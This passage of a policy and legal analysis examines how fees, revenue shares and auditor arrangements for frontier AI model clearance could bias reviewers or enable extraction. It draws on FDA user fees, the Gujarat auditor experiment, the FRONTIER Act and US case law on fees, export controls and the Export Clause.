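The "at most" is doubtful, though, because the estimate of deaths relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most cases go unreported. David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004. If 44% of the lower number died and each lost 16 years of life, the loss from this one drug was about 620,000 years, which is twice the highest estimate of the gain and enough to reverse the result. But no one can know whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx if it had never charged fees.

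#### What this means for AI

None of these studies isolates the effect of fees, because fees and deadlines were introduced together. A company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so if the FDA did approve some drugs too readily, haste is a more likely cause than a wish to please the companies. But the fees also gave the FDA a reason to hurry. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff if it missed its deadlines. A testing agency whose fees came up for renewal every few years would be under similar pressure.

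An AI agency could rush its reviews even if it charged no fees. The 2026 US framework charges nothing and gives testers up to 30 days, so they may well be arguing over safeguards in the last week. Fees could help by paying for more testers.

The drug studies would be hard to repeat for AI. A drug usually stays on the market for years while doctors report problems, but developers often replace a model within months. With perhaps 20 new frontier models a year, researchers would need over 15 years to collect as many cases as Carpenter had.

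### Auditors that the audited firm chooses

The evidence on private auditors is much stronger, because it comes from a randomized experiment. Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning it to about half of 473 plants.

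| | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor's work | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

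Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements properly, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid it, so a few dishonest firms can't fully explain the bias. Plants responded by reducing their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

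Under the usual system, auditors got 29% of readings wrong in the plants' favour despite several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got every part. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the regulator assigned an auditor but left the fee open, the auditor could demand a high price for a good report. If it set the fee but never checked the work, the plant could still pay the auditor secretly. And if it checked the work but let plants choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

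As of 2019, Gujarat had adopted only part of the design that worked. Its regulator introduced fixed fees and random assignment of auditors in January 2015 but had not started on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the delay. A government copying the experiment for AI might also leave out the rechecks because they are the expensive part.

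#### How far this applies to AI auditors

AI auditors would have the same reason to please a client who can replace them, but the same remedy is less certain to work. A second team can measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney with the same equipment. For AI, a second team could repeat a fixed set of jailbreaking attempts on the same version of a model, if the developer had kept that version. But if the second team broke through the safeguards and the first did not, the first might have been less skilled rather than less honest. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) would also have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which no instrument can measure.

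### Testing the FRONTIER Act's pay rule

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would prohibit a developer from making its yearly auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and would prohibit either company from having a financial interest in the other. The bill has no such pay rule for IVOs, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on their conflicts of interest, which could presumably include a pay rule.

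In both cases the developer would still choose who examines it, and could choose someone else next time. Suppose an IVO charges a client $10 million a year, and the client has a 90% chance of renewing each year. The IVO can expect $90 million in future fees:

$10 million × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $90 million

If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the IVO's expected fees fall to $50 million, a loss of $40 million, or four times its yearly fee. This is true even though the contract pays the same for any result. The percentages are invented, but the bill would have little effect on this calculation.

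The main pressure in the other direction is the threat of losing the licence. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. An IVO with four such clients would lose $360 million in expected fees. This threat would outweigh the $40 million only if Commerce had more than an 11% chance of catching a lenient report. That would be hard for an understaffed office to achieve, especially since catastrophes are rare and a model with weak safeguards may never cause one.

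Lawsuits would add little pressure on an IVO, because plaintiffs could sue only over death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

The bill allows something close to Gujarat's rechecks. The Under Secretary for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could presumably assign it to a different IVO. If five developers each received two reports a year, rechecking 20% of the reports would mean two extra assessments. Though the bill doesn't require it, the Under Secretary could announce that rate in advance and pick the reports by lottery, so that every IVO knew another might repeat its work.

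Congress would probably have to change the bill to introduce random assignment, because the bill requires each developer to "retain" an IVO. Commerce might be able to limit how long an IVO can serve the same client. A nonrenewable four-year term would remove the $40 million problem for that client, though the IVO would still want a good reputation among other developers.

### What a government gains by approving

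A revenue share gives the government itself a reason to be lenient. Suppose developer A from the earlier example has a new model that would add 5% to its sales, or about $280 million a month. Newer models will make it obsolete in 18 months, whenever it comes out. The government takes 15% of the model's sales, so its receipts are:

15% × monthly sales × (18 − months of delay)

| Decision | Receipts from a 15% share | Receipts from a $20 million fee due on submission |
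| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | $763 million | $20 million |
| Release after six months | $509 million | $20 million |
| Never release | $0 | $20 million |

A six-month delay costs the government $254 million under the revenue share and nothing under the fixed fee, because the developer has already paid the fee and gets no refund. A $20 million fee due only on approval would again give the government a financial stake in approving the model, though a smaller one.

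The $254 million could easily change a close decision. Suppose six more months of work would remove a 1-in-200 chance of an accident costing the public $50 billion. On average, the delay would save $250 million. A good reviewer would weigh that against what users lose by waiting. The government's receipts don't belong in the comparison, since they are only a transfer from the developer to the Treasury, but an official looking at the budget would see a loss slightly larger than the saving.

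The $254 million is near the top of the plausible range. If the model would sell for 18 months regardless of its release date, a delay would only postpone the government's income, costing it about $18 million at 5% interest. If many of the model's customers would otherwise use a competitor that also pays 15%, the government would collect most of the money anyway. Holding stock in only one developer creates a different bias, because the government could also gain by delaying that developer's competitors.

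Governments already have a milder version of this interest through taxes, and nobody seems to think that corporate tax makes the FDA approve dangerous drugs. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, which is about 3% of revenue for a company with a 15% profit margin. A 15% revenue share would be almost five times as large. A salaried tester at CAISI would have no personal reason to care about the Treasury's income from a model. Pressure would more likely come from senior officials, particularly once they had budgeted for the $763 million.

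### When an official can name a price

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute worries about the opposite of too much leniency, arguing in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that an administration can extract concessions from a developer if government approval is the only thing between the developer and its revenue.

The concessions a government seeks need not be money. Loesel writes that a government might start by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and end up asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, which began requiring companies to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended this to public chatbots the next year. Chinese regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety.

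The most an official could extract from a developer is the profit it would lose by waiting. If developer A keeps half of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, a six-month delay to its new model would lose it about $850 million in profit. It would be better off paying any smaller amount for immediate clearance, even if it knew the model was safe. If the law limited the delay to 30 days, the maximum would fall to about $140 million.

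A short deadline is therefore one of the best protections against extortion, but it could also produce the last-minute approvals that Carpenter found at the FDA. One compromise is to let the agency extend a short deadline once, for a fixed period, if it gives written reasons. An official could still abuse the extension, but would have to invent a safety problem and put it in writing.

Nobody has run an experiment on extraction, and officials who do it have good reason to hide it. The closest case in the AI industry is the chip licences of August 2025. Trump said he first wanted 20% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China and then accepted 15%. He could name a price because no law had set one. A fee fixed by statute would prevent that, but an official could still ask for something other than money.

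Loesel would keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI. He wrote this in May 2026, a month before the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Since then it has been harder to believe that a developer can safely refuse a voluntary request.

### Competing private certifiers

Another way to stop an official from extracting concessions is to take the decision away from the government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be optional. A developer that met a certifier's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

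Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that trying several approaches at once is better. He would also apply rules to the whole company instead of each model, since developers update their models almost every week.

This deals with extraction fairly well. No official could hold up a particular release, and a developer that disliked every certifier could go uncertified and face ordinary lawsuits. The government could still pressure a certifier by threatening to withdraw its authorisation, but the developer could switch to another.

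The same freedom to move between certifiers brings back the problem from Gujarat. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million a year to a developer. A strict certifier requires $150 million of extra safety work and a lenient one requires $50 million. If both charge $10 million, the developer's net gain is $40 million with the strict certifier and $140 million with the lenient one. The lenient certifier could charge several times as much and still win the client.

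Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Gujarat's experience suggests that formal powers over certifiers are not enough, and that the government also has to repeat some of their work. Repeating that work would require some of the public expertise that private certification is supposed to make less necessary.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs resemble these certifiers, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which supports the bill. But the bill would make the reviews mandatory for the largest developers, so a company that thought every IVO was too strict could not opt out. It would also protect the IVOs from lawsuits, whereas Ball wanted to protect the developers.

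### Limits of the safeguards

Charging the same fee regardless of the decision works best when developers have to take part. In a voluntary programme, a developer whose model gets a bad review can leave and not pay next year's fee.

Pooling all the fees doesn't solve this if one company supplies much of the money. In the earlier example, developer A would pay $56.5 million of a $100 million levy split among developers by revenue. If it could leave, the agency would lose over half its budget. With a compulsory levy, the agency could collect the full $100 million from whichever developers remained, but a developer could still lobby Congress to cut the programme.

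Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a new market for AI assessments might have only three or four. Many of their specialists would have worked for a leading developer or hope to, and excluding everyone with a conflict could leave nobody to assign. A lenient assessor might also expect a well-paid job at the developer later, which no rule about audit fees would prevent. Banning such jobs for a year or two would help, although it might deter some of the few people who can do the work.

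If a separate body collected the money, the people who test a model couldn't trade approval for payment. For example, the tax authorities could send the bills while CAISI tested the models without knowing who had paid. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission send their own bills, so separation isn't essential for an ordinary fee that the agency can't negotiate with each company. Separation matters much more for revenue shares and stock, where the sums are larger and officials may have more room to bargain.

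Even then, the tax authorities and CAISI both answer to the president. Moving the 2026 stock talks out of the Commerce Department would have separated them from Lutnick's work on the export controls, but the White House could still have coordinated the talks and that work.

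## What US law allows the government to charge

The White House can coordinate the people who test models and the people who collect the money, so the firmest limits on paid clearance come from Congress and the courts. Congress could charge developers almost any percentage of their domestic sales if it passed a clear law. Federal agencies can recover the cost of some services but cannot raise general revenue on their own. Congress has also banned fees on export licence applications.

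### Who can impose the charge

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises". Congress can tax people without giving them a specific benefit in return. An agency has no taxing power of its own, so a statute must authorize every charge it imposes.

The most general statute is section 9701 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1951. It lets an agency head set a charge, by regulation, for a "service or thing of value" that the agency provides. The charge must be fair and take account of the government's costs, "the value of the service or thing to the recipient", public policy and other relevant facts. The 1951 wording mentioned licences, permits, certificates and registrations.

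In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the kind of reading of the statute that an official might use to justify a revenue share, on the grounds that clearance can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer. The Federal Communications Commission had charged cable systems 30 cents per subscriber each year to recover the cost of regulating them. The justices did not believe Congress had casually given an agency the power to tax, so they read the statute narrowly. They wrote that a fee is "incident to a voluntary act", such as applying for a permit, and pays for a benefit that other people don't share. They sent the case back because the cable companies were also paying for regulation that protected the public.

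In a companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power* (1974), the Court rejected yearly charges on whole classes of electricity and gas companies. Section 9701 could therefore support an hourly fee for examining a model that a developer submitted, but not an annual levy on every developer. The fee would be allowed even though the public also gains from the examination. In *Mississippi Power & Light v. NRC* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing fees because applicants needed the reviews to get their licences.

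The administration says that CAISI's testing is voluntary and that no permit exists, so AI developers do not officially need the review to get anything. To charge a fee, the administration would have to argue that the testing itself is the service. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, may have a better basis in a separate statute, 15 U.S.C. 275a, under which it charges companies for services such as calibrating instruments. Nobody seems to have tested whether that statute covers evaluating an AI model.

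#### What Congress can authorise

Congress can let an agency charge for much more than individual services, as long as it does so clearly. In 1986 Congress told the Transportation Department to fund pipeline safety programmes with fees on pipeline operators. The department could base the fees on pipeline length, volume carried, revenues or a combination, but could not collect more than 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work. A pipeline company argued that Congress had unlawfully delegated its taxing power.

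The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), holding that the same fairly lenient rules apply whether Congress delegates the power to set a fee or a tax. But Congress "must indicate clearly its intention to delegate" the power to make companies pay for work that doesn't directly benefit them. A levy on all frontier developers, divided among them by revenue, would be much like the pipeline fee.

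The Supreme Court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding 6–3 a charge for which Congress had set no numerical limit. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. By the time of the case, the rate was more than a third. The statute required "sufficient" support for the fund's purposes, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

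After *Consumers' Research*, a court would probably also read the word "sufficient" in the FRONTIER Act's registration fee provision as a cap on the fee. The case gives less support for taking 15% of a developer's sales for general spending, because the telephone charge in that case had a defined purpose that limited the total. Congress could impose the 15% itself as an ordinary tax, but letting the Commerce Department choose any rate it liked would be a much bigger legal risk.

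The Supreme Court also limited what a president can charge under a law that doesn't mention charges. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The act lets a president restrict many kinds of foreign transactions during an emergency. By similar reasoning, a law that lets officials restrict an AI model would not automatically let them sell an exemption.

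This leaves few existing laws to choose from. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for statutes that the government could use to track and license frontier models, and concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Among the most promising partial substitutes were the emergency powers act, export controls, the Defense Production Act and conditions on federal funding. After *Learning Resources*, the emergency act is a poor basis for a charge. Export control law includes a fee ban. The part of the Defense Production Act that the Biden administration used for AI lets officials demand information, not money. Funding conditions work only if the developer wants federal funds.

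#### Limits on Congress

Bills that raise revenue have to start in the House of Representatives. Senator Sanders introduced his 50% tax on AI companies in the Senate, so the House would have to start its own version or let the Senate add the tax to a House revenue bill. A fee that pays for a particular programme is usually exempt from this rule under *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990).

Sanders's tax has a harder problem because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on owning property is direct. If a court saw the bill as a tax on the companies' property, California, with about 12% of the population, would have to supply about 12% of the money, even though many of the largest AI companies are there. The bill's defenders would presumably call it a tax on an activity, which doesn't have to be divided this way. Courts have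 accepted that description for taxes on doing business as a corporation, but those taxes did not take half the company, as Sanders's would.

### Whether the government can sell an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for most controls on AI chips, and possibly for the June directive against Anthropic's models. Under the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The ban also covers any "other authorization or other request" under the export regulations, so officials could not avoid it by calling a licence a clearance.

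Congress explicitly required a fee in the separate law on arms exports, under which brokers must register with the government and "pay a registration fee", according to the U.S. Code (2012). Arms manufacturers also pay a yearly fee that doesn't depend on their sales, according to Tom's Hardware.

Section 4815(c) bans fees "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application, but does not mention granting one. A defender of the chip share could argue that the ban therefore does not cover a charge for approval. That reading would let Commerce charge $500 million to approve an application while barring it from charging $500 to review one. Congress is unlikely to have meant that, and "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a charge for approval too. But the Congressional Research Service notes that no court appears to have interpreted the ban.

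#### The 15% share

The 15% share of Nvidia's H20 sales in China was the easiest version of the arrangement to challenge, because no statute or regulation authorized it. When the deal became public, White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said its legality was "still being ironed out".

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, refused to pay on the same legal grounds, citing the fee ban and the Constitution. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports this from the transcript that two House committees released on December 7. Teter also said under oath that "we didn't pay any 15 percent" on the few chips Nvidia shipped. If that is correct, the government never collected Nvidia's share under the August 2025 deal, and Nvidia has nothing to reclaim.

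#### The 25% tariff

The 25% tariff that replaced the 15% share does have a statutory basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a president to use this power to charge licence fees on imported oil. In *Learning Resources*, the justices also contrasted Section 232, which they said authorises duties, with the emergency powers act.

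But the oil fees were meant to reduce imports. The chip tariff exempts most chips for American use, so it falls mainly on those that enter the country for testing on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The tariff also does little to address the problem Commerce found, which was American dependence on foreign chips, because it mainly taxes chips that are about to leave the country.

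The administration could respond that a company can avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which is one aim of Section 232. It could also point out that some chips for domestic use might still owe the tariff, because the exemptions don't cover every possible use. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on trade and security, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may have made them less likely to do so.

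The tariff could also violate the fee ban. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government "simply relocated the collection point" from the licensing office to customs. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and presents one side of the case. Still, the tariff's exemptions are hard to explain except as a way to charge for the licences. Palmer (2026), in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who heard Teter's testimony, said Trump had "designed a way to get around the Constitution". That is a political opponent's interpretation, and Teter's published remarks are more restrained.

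#### The Export Clause

Congress could repeal the fee ban, but the Export Clause of the Constitution would still forbid any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State".

The Supreme Court reads the Export Clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government had taxed the premiums IBM paid foreign insurers to cover goods it was shipping abroad. The tax also applied to other insurance from foreign companies, but the Court struck it down for export shipments because the clause protects exports even from taxes that do not single them out. The Court followed *Thames & Mersey* (1915), which had treated insurance as part of the exporting process.

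A charge can survive if it is really a user fee, meaning payment for something the government provides. Congress tried this with a charge of 0.125% of cargo's value to fund harbour maintenance. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Court unanimously ruled that exporters did not owe it. Cargo's value is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a harbour, since a container of shoes may be worth far more than a container of gravel but needs the same depth of water. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* quotes the ruling's conclusion that the charge "bears the indicia of a tax".

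The harbour charge came to $1.25 million on $1 billion of cargo. A 25% charge on the same value is $250 million, or 200 times as much, and it pays for no identified service. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see how the chip charges could possibly count as user fees. Teter's testimony makes the user-fee defence even less plausible, because it suggests that Trump did not base the rate on the cost of a service. Gooding reports that Teter recalled Trump "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent.

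The better defence is that the tariff is not an export charge, because the government collects it on arrival and chips made in the United States for export to China would not owe it. But the Court has barred taxes on goods "in course of exportation" or "because of their intended exportation", and a chip that enters the country only for testing on its way to China seems to fit both descriptions. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. The challengers seem to have the stronger argument, since the Court has generally given more weight to a tax's practical effect than to its name.

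Routing Nvidia's H200s through the United States created some of this legal risk. The administration had to bring the chips into the country to collect a tariff, so they leave for China from American soil. Nvidia's H20s could travel directly from Taiwan to China, and Dong acknowledges that the clause may not apply to goods that never leave from American soil.

#### Access to a model from abroad

If the government charged for permission to offer an AI model to foreign users, the Export Clause might not apply. The clause protects "articles", and a customer in Germany who sends questions to a model in Virginia receives only text. The clause did protect services in both insurance cases, but those services helped to move physical goods. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it also protects a service that a company sells abroad without any accompanying goods.

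Sending the model's weights to a data centre in Germany looks more like exporting an article than selling remote access does, because the customer gets a copy of the product. But weights are only a file, and a court might decide that an article must be a physical object. A developer could owe a tax on remote access but avoid it by sending copies of the weights abroad, which a security agency would want to discourage.

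The fee ban applies whether or not a chatbot's answer is an "article", because it covers every request under the export regulations and does not mention goods. If Commerce had demanded a share of Anthropic's foreign sales in return for easing the June directive, it would probably have broken the statute. However, the Court has long allowed Congress to charge ordinary income tax on a company's whole net income, even when most of it comes from exports.

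### Demanding money or stock in return for a permit

Even when a statute authorizes a charge, the law limits what a government can demand for a permit. The main cases concern land. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his property in Florida and offered to protect about 11 acres in return. A water agency told him to either build on only one acre or pay for work on public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the agency denied the permit.

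In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that such a demand for money must meet the same two conditions as a demand for land. It must have a clear connection (a "nexus") to the harm the project would cause, and it must be roughly proportional to that harm. Both conditions apply even if the owner refuses the demand and the government takes nothing.

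*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) extended the rule to charges that a legislature sets in advance. A California county had made George Sheetz pay $23,420 for roads before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The justices ruled unanimously that the county was not exempt merely because elected officials had adopted the fee schedule. They did not decide whether a standard fee for a whole class of projects needs the same close fit as a demand on one owner.

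A charge for testing an AI model would easily meet these conditions, but a free stake in the company would not. Reviewing one model might cost about $1.13 million at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate. The 5% stake in OpenAI that the company reportedly discussed with officials was worth $42.6 billion, nearly 38,000 times as much. To justify the stake, the government would have to show that the model threatened $42.6 billion of harm and that owning the shares would address that harm.

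It would be difficult to get a court to apply the land cases to AI, because the majority in *Koontz* relied on the link between the agency's demand and "a specific parcel of real property", and selling a model doesn't involve one. The Court also said in *Koontz* that taxes and user fees are not takings, so a revenue share that Congress enacted as a tax would be safe from this argument.

Two older disputes over regulated products are probably more useful, though their outcomes differed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to give up trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell its products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it did not let the government require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, as a condition of selling the rest. The Court reasoned that the right to sell raisins was not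 a special government benefit, and it treated *Monsanto* as different partly because pesticides are dangerous.

A frontier model that can break into computer systems is more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*, which helps the government. But the company in *Monsanto* gave up information that regulators used to judge safety, and a developer's stock would not help reviewers judge a model. *Horne* would therefore be a fairly good precedent for the developer if officials took shares in return for clearance. It would be weaker against a cash charge, because a percentage of sales is only a debt, while shares are specific property.

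A developer could also challenge a fee under the First Amendment. In *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a licence tax on people selling religious literature. Earlier case law had allowed cities to charge for the cost of policing a parade. If publishing a model counts as speech, the government could perhaps charge for the cost of a valid review but not for the right to publish. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model itself. Courts have protected some computer code as speech but have not settled whether a model's weights qualify.

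### Where the money must go

The testing agency does not necessarily get to keep the money from a lawful charge. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), an official who receives money for the government must "deposit the money in the Treasury as soon as practicable". Under the Constitution, only Congress can then appropriate it. The original user-fee law of 1951 directed agencies to pay their fees into the Treasury, and its editors later removed those words only because section 3302 already required this, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

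If CAISI charged $1.13 million for each of 20 reviews a year under section 9701, the $22.6 million would go to the Treasury. CAISI's budget would stay at $15 million, and it would have the extra work of billing. The fee would help with staffing only if Congress raised CAISI's appropriation or let it keep the money, as the FDA can with its drug fees. NIST's statute on laboratory services is more useful because it lets the agency use a customer's payment to reimburse the budget that covered the work.

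The Treasury rule also makes it harder for a president to set up a fund that Congress doesn't control. Without approval from Congress, officials could not put a 15% revenue share into a new sovereign wealth fund, invest it and pay dividends to citizens.

Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1980 that an agency cannot keep money out of the Treasury by having a company pay a third party what the agency could have collected itself. A donation is harder to classify. Palmer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House committees that the White House had asked the company for $25 million towards Trump's ballroom project. The request came a few months before the administration allowed some chip sales to China, but the timing does not show that the two were connected. If an official did trade a licence for a donation to a private project, the money might never appear in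 the federal accounts.

### When the company agrees to pay

A company's consent does not give an agency a power that Congress withheld. In *Suwannee Steamship v. United States* (1960), the Maritime Administration had charged a shipowner for permission to transfer a ship abroad. The owner paid to get the approval, but the Court of Claims treated the payment as an illegal exaction, meaning money the government took without legal authority.

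An AI developer could use this approach to reclaim an unlawful payment for clearance. It would generally have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, so it could wait for a friendlier administration. A challenge to the chip tariff would have to go to the Court of International Trade, where the deadlines are shorter.

But the paying company often has little reason to sue. Nvidia would keep $500 million of gross profit on $1 billion of licensed chips after a 25% charge, but it would earn nothing on them if it won the case and the government then cancelled the licence. Ilya Somin, a law professor, wrote for the Cato Institute that chipmakers may also fear retaliation. He expected Trump to get away with the arrangement for now.

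Developers are sometimes less cautious, and one that already has a bad relationship with the government has less goodwill to lose. Anthropic, for example, has spent much of 2026 in court with the Defense Department over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Center for American Progress.

#### Other people who could sue

Anyone else who wants to challenge a payment needs standing, which means showing that the payment caused them a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Ordinary taxpayers and worried members of the public usually cannot show this.

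Dong lists many businesses that might qualify in the chip case, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI companies that compete with the buyers, and customers who have to wait longer for chips. Dong reasons that the payments caused whatever harm the licences did, since Trump suggested that he would not have granted the licences without the payments.

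Teter's testimony weakens that reasoning for the H20, since Nvidia apparently used its licences without paying. The remedy could also leave Nvidia's competitors worse off than before they sued. If a judge cancelled the 25% tariff but Commerce left the export licences in place, they would face the same chips at a lower cost.

Chinese buyers could challenge the charge itself if Nvidia passed it on to them, because the Supreme Court lets customers contest a tax on their supplier. But they have little interest in doing so, and Nvidia told investors that it had not passed on any of the tariff.

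State governments may have the neatest claim, because they lose tax revenue when a charge reduces a company's income. Take a $600 million tariff bill and assume that California can tax 10% of Nvidia's income. At the state's rate of 8.84%, it would lose:

$600 million × 10% × 8.84% = $5.3 million

The 10% is invented, and the loss is tiny for California. But a small loss is enough for standing if the state can trace it to the charge and cancelling the charge would remove the loss. A state could use the same method against a federal revenue share on AI models if the developer could deduct the payment from its taxable income.

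For models, a competitor still waiting for clearance might be an even better plaintiff. If one developer paid and got its answer in a week while another refused to pay and was still waiting after two months, the second could cite lost sales and ask the court to order a decision on the same terms. It would need evidence that payment explained the difference in timing.

Even a plaintiff with standing would have limited grounds to sue, because Congress exempted Commerce's decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on challenging agencies. Courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and specific command, and Dong thinks the fee ban is such a command. Two earlier challenges to the licensing office failed because the plaintiffs could not identify one. Plaintiffs can also bring constitutional claims, including one under the Export Clause.

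#### The suits so far

The known suits come from shareholders and challenge the companies as much as the government. On January 14, 2026, two Nvidia stockholders sued in Delaware for company records about the promised payments, alleging possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). The stockholders cited the fee ban but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

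On March 5, an Intel investor sued the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department over the sale of about 10% of the company to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported that the suit seeks money for alleged breaches of duty by Intel's leaders. It is unclear how far either case has progressed, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the chip charges are legal.

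Shareholder suits could still matter a good deal for AI companies. Directors have to act in the company's interest, and "the government expected it" is a weak justification for an illegal payment. Because Teter refused to pay the 15%, Nvidia's directors did not have to justify paying it.

### Four designs

These are the likely results for four ways of charging a developer:

| Design | Legal basis | Main legal obstacle | Who can spend the money | Likely result |
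| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-recovery fee in a new statute | The statute | Few, if the fee matches the cost | The testing agency, if Congress allows it | Lawful |
| Agency fee without a new statute | Section 9701, or NIST's law on laboratory services | The agency must provide a specific service to the payer | Congress under section 9701; possibly NIST under its own law | Lawful only for individual reviews |
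| 15% share under an export licence | None | The fee ban, and perhaps the Export Clause | Congress | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Voluntary gift of stock | Laws on gifts to the government | Proof that the gift was voluntary | Depends on the gift law | Lawful if unconnected to clearance |

For the statutory fee, Congress would need to name the payers, tie the total to the cost of the work and say who keeps the money. Under *Skinner* and *Consumers' Research*, it could then divide the levy among developers by revenue. The fee could probably also cover models that developers sell abroad, since it would be based on the cost of testing and not the value of the exports. Congress would need to define cost carefully, because if the agency could also charge for unrelated research, developers could reasonably complain that they were paying for something Congress had not authorised.

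An agency acting alone would have to publish a regulation before charging a fee. Commerce could propose charging $337 an hour for testing that a developer requests, and the fee would have a fair chance of being upheld in court. Commerce could not charge that developer for CAISI's general research, or charge a developer that never submitted a model. A developer could also decline the test and owe nothing. But if officials restricted its model because it refused, the test would no longer be voluntary, and the government would have to identify the law that allowed it to require the test.

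The fee ban alone makes the 15% share unlawful, so a court would not need to consider the Constitution. If a developer earned $1 billion from foreign customers under an export licence and signed a contract to pay $150 million, the contract could not override the ban. The developer could pay, keep selling and sue for a refund within six years. Congress could remove the statutory problem by amending the ban and enacting the 15% share as a tax. The tax might survive a constitutional challenge for remote access to a model, if courts decide that a service is not an "article", but it would very likely fail for chips.

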